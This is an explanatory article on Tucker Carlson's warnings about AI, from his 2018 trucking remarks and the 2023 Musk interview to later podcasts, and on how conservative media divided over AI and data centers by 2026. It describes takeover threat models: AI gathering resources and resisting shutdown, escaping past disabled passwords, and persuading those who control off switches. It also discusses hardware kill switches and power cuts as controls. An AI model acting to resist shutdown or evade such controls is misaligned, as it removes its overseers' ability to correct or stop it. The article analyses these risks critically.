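# Tucker Carlson's warnings about AI and the spread of AI alarm in right-wing media

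## What did Carlson say about AI before and during the 2023 interview with Elon Musk?

Tucker Carlson is an American conservative commentator who, until April 2023, hosted *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, an hour-long opinion and interview show at 8 p.m. on Fox News, the country's main conservative cable channel. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Into the Tuckerverse* (2023) called it the most popular cable news show in history and argued that Carlson made news as well as interpreting it, because he pursued stories that most big-name pundits had left alone. His ratings also gave him unusual power inside Fox. According to The New York Times' *How Tucker Carlson Reshaped Fox News* (2023), he could shut down anchors and junior employees who objected to his rhetoric.

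On April 17 and 18, 2023, Carlson used that slot for a long interview with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and, at the time, the owner of Twitter. Much of it concerned takeover risk, the danger that AI systems escape human control and then kill, rule or permanently disempower people.

The usual argument for taking that danger seriously is that a capable enough AI system would have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if it hated no one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers, money and influence, and very hard to reach once someone has switched the system off. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote an early popular book on the subject, described these drives in a recording that WXXI's *Connections with Evan Dawson* broadcast: "They'll start out being our tools, but quickly, we could become their tools." The worry is greatest for superintelligence,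 AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task.

AI can cause social harms even if people never lose control of it. These include lost jobs, surveillance, political bias and data centers' heavy use of power and water. Carlson first complained about jobs, and he has since warned about both social harms and loss of control, sometimes in the same sentence.

### Trucks, and then machines smarter than people

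In 2018, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro interviewed Carlson on his podcast, the *Sunday Special*. Referring to a passage in Carlson's book, Shapiro asked whether he would want the federal government to ban driverless trucks from the roads. Carlson answered "Are you serious?" and then "In a second," according to WFLA (2023), a Florida radio station. The Manhattan Institute's *Autonomous Trucking and the Truckers* quotes the first part as "Are you joking?" Carlson's reason was that driving a truck is the top job in every state for men with only a high school degree. He was less concerned about the lost wages than about the consequences of so many men losing their work at once.

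He made the same case in a separate talk covered by the North State Journal. He told construction workers to worry too, pointing to a video of a 3D-printed house built in 24 hours. He complained that the Obama administration had put almost half a billion dollars into research on self-driving vehicles while nobody in Washington discussed the jobs at stake. He called the coming losses "a social disaster waiting to happen" and said President Trump should ban self-driving trucks. The North State Journal described him as a onetime free-market devotee and said a bigger change was hard to imagine.

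Carlson's argument was about jobs, not the risk of an AI takeover. By his reasoning, a truck that drives itself flawlessly is the worst case, because it puts the driver out of work for good. But the exchange shows that five years before the Musk interview, he was already willing to have the government ban a useful AI product, the step most conservatives would find hardest. The clip was circulating again on right-wing Twitter in early April 2023, and WFLA's commentator found it interesting to see who took which side.

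The interview with Barrat is the closer precedent. Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* came out in 2013, appeared on *Tucker Carlson Today*, a program of long interviews on Fox's streaming service, Fox Nation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Humans must create ‘friendly’ machines as artificial intelligence gets smarter, author says*, Carlson said that AI could get out of control, and Barrat replied, "This is a big deal." Barrat also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the short-term problem is who controls AI and the long-term problem is whether anyone can.

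Barrat then described to Carlson what people in the field call the intelligence explosion. People have taught AI a large share of human skills, and AI research is itself a skill, so at some point AI becomes better than people at designing AI. From then on, each generation of machines builds a better and faster successor, and "AI sets the pace of intelligence growth, not humans." Barrat drew a flat line in the air for human IQ and a steep curve for machines. He concluded that people are on course to make machines much smarter than themselves, and added, "Now, we have to make them friendly." In the older literature, a "friendly" AI is one whose goals stay compatible with human welfare even after it has outgrown human supervision.

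This interview probably took place in May 2022. The Examiner's story is undated, but it links to a piece about the universe expanding faster than expected, a finding that was in the news that month. It also doesn't mention ChatGPT, which a story on the subject from early 2023 probably would have. If that date is right, Carlson presented the standard AI takeover argument to Fox viewers about eleven months before Musk did, and about six months before ChatGPT was released.

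In 2023 Carlson returned to AI with a far more famous guest and a far larger audience. The Barrat interview is evidence that he already knew the argument, but not that he believed it, since he interviewed many people on many subjects.

### The spring of 2023

AI had become much harder to ignore by the time Carlson interviewed Musk. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Late that month, an open letter (the "pause letter") asked AI labs to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, warning of "loss of control of our civilization." Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The botified newsletter *Elon Musk's wild interview with Tucker Carlson about AI* reported about 26,000 signatures by the week of the interview.

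A day after the letter, *Time* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades. He thought six months was far too short. He proposed an international agreement to shut down large AI training runs worldwide, which governments would enforce, if necessary by airstrikes on data centers that violated it. He was not calling for private individuals to attack buildings, though a short summary could easily give that impression.

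At least one conservative magazine discussed both texts before Carlson did. The American Spectator published *If AI ‘Wants’ to Destroy Us, It Can. But Why Would It?* the week after the letter appeared. Its columnist loved AI but thought it "may essentially wipe out humanity," and he saw little that anyone could do about it. He was sure the letter would achieve nothing.

### What Carlson told viewers to expect

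Carlson recorded the interview on April 13. He often gave his full hour to a single big guest. Bauder (2023) reported in *After months of banishment Donald Trump is back on Fox News* that Carlson had spent an entire program on Donald Trump the Tuesday before the recording. The Musk interview ran over two evenings.

Carlson's clearest recorded comments on AI come from the morning of the first broadcast, when he promoted it on the network's breakfast show, *Fox & Friends*. Fox News quoted him as saying Musk's position had always been that without brakes AI "could end up destroying everything that we have." He added, "This is as dangerous as nuclear weapons," though it is not quite clear whether he was still summarizing Musk or giving his own opinion. He then gave his own view that the "deeper problem" was "not simply that it will become autonomous and turn us all into slaves." AI would also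 "control our understanding of reality," and do so dishonestly. Someone could program it "to lie to us for political effect," which he called an attack on democracy.

Carlson accepted the risk of an AI takeover in passing but ranked it below a complaint about political bias. He also wrongly described ChatGPT as owned by Microsoft and Google. Microsoft backed OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, and Google was OpenAI's chief competitor.

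His introduction that evening seems to have made similar points. *Could artificial intelligence pose a threat to humanity?* (2023), a post on the Technewertoday blog, paraphrases him as telling viewers that OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to keep AI open to everyone, that Musk lost control of it while running his other companies, and that it was now a commercial firm influenced by Microsoft and, to a degree, by the Democratic Party. It also includes the comparison with nuclear weapons. Carlson seems to have added the part about the Democrats, since Musk's grievance in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, is that OpenAI had allied itself with Microsoft and stopped being a nonprofit.

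### What Musk said, and what Carlson asked

Musk began by saying that humans are the smartest creatures known on earth and asking "what happens when something vastly smarter than the smartest person comes along?" He thought the outcome was hard to predict and a reason for caution. He considered AI more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or badly built cars because "it has the potential of civilization destruction." KTVZ, an Oregon television station, quoted him as saying that people might think the chance was small, but it was "non-trivial."

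Musk then turned to regulation, which he said he disliked after long experience with it in cars and rockets. The Western Standard, a Canadian conservative outlet, gives the fullest account of his proposal. He argued that AI should have its own federal agency, as food and drugs, aviation and communications already do. It would start as a group that only tries to understand the technology, then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules, which Musk expected the main companies to accept gradually. He wanted to move quickly because governments tend to regulate after a disaster, which may be too late with AI, since "AI may be in control at that point." National Review quotes him as adding, "That's definitely where things are headed."

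In response, Carlson asked his most direct question about takeover, which was whether AI could seize power and reach a stage where "you couldn't turn it off" and it made people's decisions for them. "Yeah, absolutely," Musk said. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire Carlson had co-founded, used that answer in its headline, *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization*. The exchange was the plainest statement of takeover risk in the two evenings, though Carlson described the risk and Musk only agreed.

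The most widely repeated anecdote was about Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Musk said that the two had been close friends, that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk late into the night about AI safety, and that OpenAI existed because of those talks. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that his perception was that "Larry was not taking AI safety seriously." Musk estimated that Google had about three quarters of the world's AI talent at the time, and said it had more computers than anyone. Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* reproduced an exchange in which Musk told Carlson that Page wanted "basically a digital god." Musk said that when he asked how they would make sure humanity was all right, Page called him a "speciesist," a term modeled on "racist" for someone who unfairly favors his own species.

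This is Musk's version of a private conversation. He said there were witnesses but named none, and Futurism had asked Google for comment but had no reply by the time it published. The story is effective because it turns a technical worry into a question of loyalty to human beings. Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) took it that way, and the columnist's favorite moment was Musk's retort to Page, "What are you?"

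Carlson then asked for specifics. He said AI could write college papers and songs, and much of that was fun, but he wanted to know exactly what was dangerous. Musk described a superintelligent AI that writes extremely well, keeps learning what persuades people, and uses that skill on social media. He said it might shift public opinion in a very bad direction, and asked how anyone would know. On the second evening, he applied this to elections. In an exchange quoted in *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023), he said people would probably use AI as a tool in campaigns, but asked, if the AI is smart enough, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?"

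Takeover risk and political bias are most easily confused when the subject is persuasion, since an AI could manipulate voters for its own ends or a company could tilt its chatbot toward one party. Musk moved abruptly from the first concern to the second. He said ChatGPT's makers were "training the AI to lie." The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* includes his explanation that the developers were teaching it to comment on some things and stay silent on others, when it should say what the data supported. He called this training political correctness and another way of being untruthful.

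Musk's remedy was TruthGPT. He described Microsoft with OpenAI, and Google with its AI lab DeepMind, as the two heavyweights in the field. According to the newsletter botified, it was Carlson who then said that the world seemed to need "a third option," and Musk agreed that he would try to create one. The newsletter described the exchange as sounding rehearsed. The plan predated the interview. Nevada records date the founding of Musk's company X.AI to March 9, before the pause letter appeared. Musk's fear of an AI race may have been sincere, but viewers were hearing a warning about AI from someone who was planning a competing product.

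Musk described TruthGPT as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tries to understand the universe. He thought this might be the best path to safety, because such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to how humans could hunt down all chimpanzees but don't, because they are glad chimpanzees exist and want to protect their habitat. The comparison offers little reassurance, since chimpanzees are endangered and live where and how humans allow them to. Humans in that position would have survived an AI takeover but lost control over their own lives, which is what "permanently disempower" means.

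The larger problem is that removing political bias from AI and keeping AI under human control are separate tasks. An AI could escape control even if it were politically neutral. Bias might also be compatible with complete obedience, since if Musk was right about ChatGPT, its developers got the slant they wanted. Carlson had already said on *Fox & Friends* whether bias or takeover worried him more.

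### Who brought up blowing up the server farms

On the second evening of the interview, Carlson raised the idea of destroying server farms, which he attributed to other people. According to the transcript in The Daily Wire's *Musk*, he said, "You've heard people say we should just blow up the server farms." He explained their reasoning, that once AI gets rolling there is no way to slow it down, and asked Musk what he thought.

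Fox's write-up, by Halon, leaves Carlson out. It attributes the suggestion to "pundits and others" and describes it as a last resort if AI surpasses human control. Carlson went further, saying that unnamed people wanted to act early because acting later would not work. The most likely source is Yudkowsky's essay, which was less than three weeks old, but if so, Carlson's question left out the governments, the agreement and the rogue site that the essay described.

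Musk took seriously the practical question of how to shut down a powerful AI. He said the most powerful AI would need something like 100,000 powerful computers working together, not a laptop or a phone. Only a limited number of places could house them, he said, and anyone could find those places from space by their heat. He was not suggesting that anyone blow them up "right now," and added that "you don't have to blow it up. You can just cut the power." He said governments should have a contingency plan to shut off the sites' electricity and connections.

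Carlson pressed Musk on what would have to happen before a government was justified in cutting off someone's power or signal. Musk admitted that he had no precise answer, but gave the example of a superintelligent system whose administrator passwords had stopped working, so that nobody could slow it down with software commands. In that case, he wanted "some kind of hardware off switch." Carlson said "Yes" and did not pursue the point.

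The off switch is a sensible precaution, but it has a gap that Musk himself had pointed out. An AI that gets its way by persuading people gives no warning as obvious as a failed password, and the people it persuades may include those who control the switch. Carlson did not raise this problem. He neither endorsed nor rejected the more violent idea he had put to Musk, though he made the suggestion as his own on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2024.

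Fox dismissed Carlson on April 24, 2023, six days after the second part aired. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Tucker Carlson* links the dismissal to a series of scandals, including a former employee's accusation that he had enabled a hostile workplace for the women on his staff. Carlson says his dismissal was a condition of Fox's defamation settlement with Dominion, the voting-machine company. Neither explanation involves AI. On December 11 he announced the Tucker Carlson Network, a subscription media company whose main program is *The Tucker Carlson Show*.

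## What has Carlson argued about AI since leaving Fox?

Carlson went further than he had on Fox when he appeared in April 2024 on Joe Rogan's podcast, the most popular in the world. According to All Israel News' *'People will worship AI as a god,' Tucker Carlson warns*, Rogan explained where he thought AI was heading by comparing biological intelligence to a caterpillar that makes a cocoon without knowing why. The cocoon would "give birth to artificial life, digital life," and he thought this was much closer than most people wanted to admit. At a certain point, Rogan said, AI "essentially becomes a god."

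Rogan didn't present this as a catastrophe. He remarked that only humans think humans are important (Biles, 2024, *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*). His theory resembles that of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and Google engineering director he had interviewed the month before. Kurzweil has written that machine intelligence could one day fill the universe, which would then "wake up."

Carlson replied that a machine might surpass the human brain and still not be a god, because people had made it. But he thought AI would probably "get away from us" and end up controlling us. If it was bad for people, he said, "we should strangle it in its crib, right now." He asked, "And why not just blow up the data centers? Why is that hard?" If AI was going to become the threat Rogan had described, he said, people had a moral obligation to "murder it immediately," and they needn't feel bad about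 it because it wasn't alive.

Carlson was asking, rhetorically, why people who really believed that AI would wipe out or enslave humanity were letting it happen. He did not lay out a plan, and he named no building, date or person to carry one out.

### Testing the argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, Carlson's reply looks like this:

1. If AI is going to threaten humanity's survival or freedom, people have a duty to destroy it at once.
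2. AI is going to become such a threat.
3. AI is not alive, so destroying it does it no wrong.
4. AI runs in data centers, so blowing them up would destroy it.
5. Therefore, people should blow up the data centers now.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because it also requires that nothing less destructive would work. Musk had told Carlson a year earlier that governments could cut the power. Unlike a bombing, a power cut kills nobody at the site, and engineers can reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false.

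Nearly all the rest of Carlson's argument depends on the "if," which he stated in several ways. AI might be "bad for people," it might threaten humanity, or it might exterminate or enslave everyone. Only something like extermination or enslavement could begin to justify bombs. Alcohol is bad for people, but nobody concludes that we should blow up distilleries. Carlson also took the prediction largely from Rogan, who had offered a metaphor about caterpillars. The exchange gave listeners who didn't already accept the danger little reason to do so, though there is a real argument for expecting a takeover, and Barrat had presented part of it to Carlson on Fox Nation.

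Suppose the danger is only probable. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody attacks the data centers, *r* the chance that remains after an attack, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. To justify the attack, its expected benefit, (*p* − *r*) × *L*, has to exceed the harm it does plus the value of whatever good the AI would have done. The case for the attack therefore depends on how much it lowers the risk, which may be very little even when the risk is high.

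If the chance of human extinction were 10%, to use a made-up number, and bombing lowered it to 9%, the attack would save 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive, in expectation. So uncertainty alone is a poor reason to dismiss drastic measures, and Carlson doesn't need his "if" to be certain. But bombing might also start a war, or push AI research into secret military sites where people take fewer precautions. In that case *r* is larger than *p*, and the attack makes the catastrophe more likely.

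Carlson never said who he meant by "we". A private citizen who bombed a data center would be committing a serious crime because of a disputed forecast. Any principle that excused this would also excuse someone who bombed a vaccine factory in the sincere belief that it threatened humanity. Elected governments have a better claim to act, since legislators can hear evidence and courts can review an order. They also have less need to use force, at least within their own borders, because they can withdraw a permit or disconnect a site.

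The point about AI not being alive applies only to the software. Guards and technicians work in data centers, which may also hold hospital records or process payments, so anyone who destroyed one would have reason to feel bad about the people harmed.

Many other countries also have data centers. If Americans destroyed only their own, those in China would keep running, and an American strike on China's would be an act of war. Even a successful strike might not destroy the AI, because engineers can store copies of a trained model elsewhere, and researchers would still know how to build another. The state-enforced treaty in Yudkowsky's *Time* essay was meant to deal with this. It would be difficult because rival powers must agree to it and be able to check that the others comply, but it at least addresses a problem that Carlson ignores in his question.

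Biles reports that Carlson likened the debate over AI to the one over the atomic bomb, and argued that if it's immoral to unleash a godlike power on civilians, it may be unwise to let AI escape our control. That comparison also suggests a treaty, since governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, imperfectly, mostly through agreements and inspections.

The question is more useful as a test of sincerity. If a developer says that AI may well kill everyone and then goes back to building it, it's reasonable to ask whether he means it. But plenty of people could believe in the danger and still refuse to bomb anything because they think it would be wrong or would fail, so their refusal isn't evidence that they are pretending.

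### God and ChatGPT

Carlson also began to raise a religious objection in the Rogan interview. He saw "a spiritual component" in AI and predicted that people would worship it as a god. This objection is separate from takeover risk. If the problem is that people will worship something they made, a perfectly obedient AI could be just as bad as a rebellious one, and an off switch would not help.

Carlson discussed AI on his own show in 2024 with Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit. On September 10, 2025, he interviewed a more prominent guest, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. That episode, titled "God, Elon Musk and the Mysterious Death of His Former Employee," also covered subjects other than AI.

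In The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), Carlson opens by asking whether ChatGPT is alive. He says that such systems seem to reason, make independent judgments and produce results that nobody programmed in. Altman replies that they aren't alive and don't seem alive to him. He says they do nothing unless someone asks and have no sense of agency or autonomy.

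Talking to Rogan, Carlson had stated as a fact that AI wasn't alive, and had argued that destroying it therefore needn't trouble anyone's conscience. Now he was less sure. Whether AI is alive matters less for takeover risk than it seems to, because a system can pursue a goal without being alive in any ordinary sense. Altman's description also fit chatbots better than the AI agents that OpenAI and others were already selling in 2025, which could work through a long task alone after a single instruction.

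Carlson then turned to morality. Less than ten minutes in, he asked who decides what shapes ChatGPT's moral compass, according to The American Spectator's *The Digital Crucifixion of Christianity*. Altman talked about philosophers and ethicists, and the magazine's columnist complained that he never used the word "religion." Altman also admitted that his work troubled him. Roytburg (2025) took the headline *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* from his account and thought he sometimes came across as a "Frankenstein-esque figure."

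On November 16 the Tucker Carlson Network posted part of the interview as a separate clip. A short commentary with the same title as the clip, *Sam Altman's Dystopian Vision to Replace God With AI* (2025), summarizes Carlson's view that AI is technically a religion because it is a higher power that people look to for guidance. The commentary also notes that he kept asking about the moral framework and narrowed the question each time.

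This definition of religion is too broad. People look to doctors and advice columnists for guidance, and a person can consult a chatbot about a divorce without revering it. The clip's title is the network's accusation against Altman, whose answer about philosophers doesn't express a wish to replace God. But Carlson's underlying question doesn't depend on theology. If a very large number of people take their moral problems to one company's product, it matters who at the company decides how the product answers.

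In October 2025, between the Altman interview and the clip, Carlson hosted Conrad Flynn for an episode on the occult and the Antichrist. Its full title also promised advice on avoiding the Mark of the Beast, which in the Book of Revelation is a mark that people need to buy or sell. In the opening monologue, which Cockatoo's *The Occult, Kabbalah, the Antichrist's Newest Manifestation* transcribes, Carlson recalled the first time someone called something "demonic" in one of his interviews. He said this happened no more than six years earlier and had completely shocked him because the word was spiritual, not political.

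That monologue is about a word, and treating it as a statement about AI would be a stretch. It does show how far Carlson's vocabulary had moved since he worried about truck drivers. Arguments about probabilities and safety tests are largely irrelevant to someone who thinks AI is literally demonic, because that person objects to AI itself rather than its possible effects.

### Jobs first, then repression

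Two months later, on December 13, 2025, Carlson talked mainly about work and government power on the *All-In* podcast. Its hosts are technology investors, and one of them, David Sacks, was also President Trump's adviser on AI. According to Shortform's summary of the episode, Carlson called the risks of AI, especially job losses, "super obvious." He cited estimates that Amazon could eliminate 600,000 jobs, and he feared that governments and corporations would use AI to watch people and control what they read.

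Rude Vulture's *Tucker Carlson Warns AI Will Eliminate Jobs* explains how he connected these fears. Carlson predicted that in "the obvious next 10 years," AI will destroy a great many jobs, and governments will then use it to keep the population under control. He had already warned about job losses in his 2018 case against driverless trucks. On *All-In*, he added that AI would be used to suppress the upheaval it caused.

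He also complained that "no one has explained why we should be excited about this." Companies usually tell customers how a new product will improve their lives, he argued, but AI had arrived with abstract claims and ominous warnings. Video Highlight's summary of the same episode includes an acknowledgment, apparently Carlson's, that AI might improve medical diagnosis, but not by enough to outweigh the risks.

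It's harder to tell how much of the discussion of repression came from Carlson. Rude Vulture says he attacked "safety" as a vague term that social media companies had used to justify suppressing opinions, and that he was not worried about sentient machines. Video Highlight's summary, which was evidently made by software and calls the guest "Tucker Paulson," rarely identifies the speaker. It lists the same points alongside criticism of the Biden administration's diversity policies for AI and a claim that many alarmist stories about AI come from the far left. That last claim fits Sacks much better, because Carlson had just been raising the alarm himself, and some of the other points may also be Sacks's. If Carlson did dismiss the threat of sentient machines, he would seem to be retreating from what he told Rogan.

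The hosts responded in several ways on jobs. Sacks cited a report by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that attributed only 4.7% of that year's layoffs to AI, and he expected the effects to unfold over 20 or 30 years. Another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, said that skilled trades were thriving and that some electricians earned up to $700,000 a year. Jason Calacanis was closer to Carlson. He predicted street protests over lost jobs, though he thought cheaper and better services would eventually make up for the losses.

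One year's layoffs can't refute Carlson's forecast for the next decade, though Sacks's 4.7% figure was a fair reply to anyone who said that AI had already caused mass unemployment. The figure also leaves out people whom companies never hire, such as a young person who can't find a first job because employers are using AI instead. According to Video Highlight, investors on the show reported that businesses were buying AI products specifically to avoid taking on more staff.

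The speakers disagreed less about government power, since they seem to have shared a worry about surveillance and censorship, but they differed over what to do. One warned that people on the right might end up supporting more government intervention in AI without meaning to. There was also a geopolitical argument for pressing ahead, that countries that have to import their AI could become vassal states of those that export it.

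### Data centers

Carlson heard a version of the geopolitical case again in May 2026 from Kevin O'Leary, the Canadian investor and television personality, who came on *The Tucker Carlson Show* to defend a data center project in Utah. StationLM's *The Tucker Carlson Show* quotes O'Leary as saying he was "on a mission here to compete." O'Leary argued that China doesn't want Americans to build data centers, or new gas turbines to power them, because it knows this is how the United States would solve its shortage of grid power.

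Carlson argued that clear thinking about such a technology would start with preventing "anyone with institutional power from having it," because it would eliminate everyone else's freedom. The possibility that an American institution might develop it first did not reassure him. O'Leary was arguing about which country should have the most powerful AI, while Carlson doubted that any government or large company should have it.

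Each argument had a weak point. Even if O'Leary was right about what China wants, it doesn't follow that the project is good for the people of Utah, or that Washington would use AI any more gently on its own citizens. But his argument about competition is relevant to the question Carlson had put to Rogan, because if America gave up its data centers, it would still have to live with other countries' data centers.

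Carlson's rule would also be very hard to carry out. The most powerful AI needs enormous numbers of computers that only large institutions can afford, so keeping it from everyone with institutional power would nearly prevent it from existing. Enforcing the rule would take a government strong enough to inspect and overrule the world's richest companies, and that government would have the kind of power he distrusts. He could answer that a state that bans a technology is less dangerous than one that uses it. That seems right to a point, as long as someone can check that the state obeys its own ban.

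The same month, Carlson accused AI's developers of promising "a slave state run by machines." The phrase combines two of his fears, a government that represses its people and machines that rule them. He also repeats the sincerity test from the Rogan interview by using the developers' own words against them. But "promising" is unfair. Musk had told Carlson in person that AI could take control, but he said it as a warning. Developers usually promise cheaper services and better medicine. Carlson's charge is more defensible if he means that some developers describe a disaster as possible and keep building anyway.

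In August 2026 Carlson devoted an episode to water and power. He had already complained to Rogan about how much electricity AI uses and how little environmental activists seemed to say about it, but only as an aside in a conversation about the end of the human race.

Carlson's emphasis had clearly changed. Takeover risk dominated the Rogan interview, religion became prominent in the autumn of 2025, and from that December he talked mostly about social harms, starting with jobs and surveillance and moving on to data centers. It is less certain how much his beliefs changed. The people he was talking to account for some of the shift, since Rogan had brought up digital life and O'Leary had come to discuss a data center. Carlson's "slave state" remark also shows that he still had machine rule in mind in 2026.

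The distinction matters in practice because a developer can answer complaints about electricity by building its own power plant, as O'Leary's gas turbines suggest, and complaints about water by choosing a cooling system that uses less, but neither step makes the AI in the data center easier to control. A county can also refuse a building permit over water supply without deciding whether superintelligence is coming.

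Carlson also disagrees with Trump about data centers. In July 2026, after New York's governor had halted new data centers there, Trump wrote that the taxes and jobs they bring amount to "LIQUID GOLD." In the same post, reproduced in *President Trump Highlights Importance of Data Centers* (Sundance, 2026), he added that data centers must pay for their own water and power and that anything left over goes back to the state and local community. That requirement addresses the complaint about who pays, but not the complaint about scarcity, because a company can pay for every gallon it uses and still leave less for nearby farms.

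Trump had not softened his support for data centers by the time of Carlson's August episode, even though his own party was warning of a growing backlash, as Wilkins (2026) reported on August 24 in *Trump Says You're a Rube If You Don't Want a Data Center*. By then, Carlson had broken with Trump over much more than AI. In *All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard* (2026), a July 1 interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he spoke of pitying Trump and planning a new political party. His old network was closer to the president, and by late September several Fox hosts were pushing back against conservative anger over AI, as Tesfaye (2026) reported in *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*.

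## How far has AI alarm spread among right-wing media and their audiences?

In the spring of 2026, conservative hosts argued with one another about AI, sometimes within the same company. On May 14, Matt Walsh of The Daily Wire asked what good beating China would do if it meant millions of lost jobs and surveillance "every hour of the day." Four days later, his colleague Ben Shapiro responded to worries about data centers' water use by pointing to the water used to grow almonds.

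Both quotations appear in Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, a mid-2026 survey. Media Matters is a liberal watchdog that monitors conservative media to criticize it. It picked quotations, mostly from May and June, and sorted them by whether they criticized or supported AI. It did not count how many hosts held each view, so the lists show which arguments aired but not which view was more common among hosts.

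The sorting into supporters and critics is also rough. Joe Rogan counts as a supporter because he suggested that AI could find waste in the federal budget, though he had told Carlson two years earlier that AI "essentially becomes a god." Chamath Palihapitiya, who had answered Carlson's pessimism about jobs on the *All-In* podcast, counts as a critic for saying that AI hasn't raised big companies' profit margins, which is a complaint about a bad investment and has little to do with danger.

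### What the critics fear

Megyn Kelly, a former Fox anchor who now has her own show, has a mixture of worries close to Carlson's. In April 2026 her guests included Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI. In May she said she was "very worried about AI" and that people weren't talking enough about the "existential threat" it could pose to human life. She also feared the "elimination of all of our children's livelihoods," and in June she argued that the American public should own a piece of AI because it was going to take their jobs. Public ownership might replace some lost wages, but it would not reduce the risk of extinction, and people who depended on AI's profits might want companies to build it faster.

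Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts *War Room*, has signed several open letters about AI, including at least one about takeover risk. But in the remark Media Matters quotes, he endorsed as "100% correct" a video in which the influencer Mike Cernovich warned that data centers would support "cradle to the grave surveillance." Terry Schilling, who runs the conservative American Principles Project, used the language of takeover on Bannon's show, saying that AI wants to "subjugate us and colonize all of rural America," but he went on to talk about energy bills, water costs and falling land values.

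The conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones warns of people using AI to do extreme harm, which is easy to mistake in the same way for a warning that humans will lose control of it. He said that "the globalists are deploying it to replace us" and complained that there was not enough hype about the danger. The plot he describes works only if AI does what the globalists want.

Walsh's worries about jobs and surveillance also concern social harms, as do those of Mollie Hemingway, a Fox News contributor. Hemingway sympathized with graduates who booed commencement speakers for praising AI, because the graduates faced such a poor job market. Candace Owens told her audience to "cause an uproar" over data centers planned in their communities, but her quoted remarks don't include her reasons. Apart from Carlson, Kelly is the only prominent host on the list of critics who clearly raises a threat to human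 survival in the quoted remarks.

The defenders mostly answered the complaints about social harms. Shapiro blamed high energy prices on heavier regulation in Democratic states, and said that AI would lower prices in general by making workers more productive. His point about almonds is fair as a national comparison, but it won't reassure a dry county with a new data center. Greg Gutfeld of Fox News said that AI would create as many jobs as it eliminated, and compared it to the automobile. The automobile did create many jobs for people, but it also replaced horses, and much of the argument about AI and work is over whether today's workers will find new jobs, as people did then, or be replaced, as horses were.

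Dan Bongino, a podcaster and former deputy director of the FBI, called the environmental criticism "an op." He admitted data centers were unpopular but said China would otherwise use advanced AI to hack American banks and water plants, so "we don't have a choice." On Fox Business, Kevin O'Leary accused the Chinese government of fueling the protests against data centers. Fox later apologized on air and said there was "no evidence" for the claim.

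### The open letters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had organized the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bannon and Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded TheBlaze, signed it. Media Matters cites another letter, from March 2026, among those that asked for limits on AI or rules for its development. It reports that Bannon co-signed at least two of these letters before May.

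In a May 2026 letter, more than 60 "loyal allies of President Trump," including Bannon, urged the government to test AI models for security and to require its approval. This is a more conventional request than the ban proposed in October, and someone could support it without having thought about superintelligence. Testing whether a model can break into a bank may reveal little about whether it would resist shutdown.

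On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government early access to new models so it could assess cybersecurity risks before release. The signers had asked for approval, but the order only requested access. It's also hard to credit them with the order, because officials were already fighting over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly wanted tighter barriers to such models, while David Sacks opposed regulation.

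### Glenn Beck's two positions

Beck has expressed an unusually strong fear of AI takeover, but he also defends data centers. In July 2025, when Musk's xAI released Grok 4, Beck said this was "the last year that we have before things get really weird," as quoted in The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). He later interviewed Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. The Blaze reported that Beck had signed Tegmark's petition and urged his audience to do the same, saying, "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology."

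He had also attacked Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners for power plants and data centers, in an essay on the website of The Glenn Beck Program that called AI "the ultimate jailer." But in June 2026 he said that people who simply opposed data centers were wrong. He asked listeners who didn't want one in their county how they would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China."

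Beck's support for both the petition and data centers is consistent on one reading, because a country could use its data centers for AI that writes software or reads X-rays and still forbid anyone to train a superintelligence. But his case for data centers depends on the prospect of an "all-powerful" Chinese AI, which is the kind of system the petition would ban. If someone in China does build it, a data center in Ohio helps only if Americans also build such a system and manage to control it.

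Tegmark had already addressed this on Beck's show, where he called the race to superintelligence a "suicide race" because whoever reached it would lose control. He argued that neither Washington nor Beijing would want that. Beck's later argument makes sense if he doubts that China would stop. But then he also needs a reason to expect that an American superintelligence would stay under control, and his petition was based on the assumption that nobody yet has such a reason.

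Criticism of data centers that doesn't mention losing control of AI is also common. Tom Ellsworth, a co-host of the *PBD Podcast*, said that data centers "deserve the rap they're getting" for their noise and their use of water and power, but thought that legislation could offset some of the problems.

### An Anthropic researcher resigns

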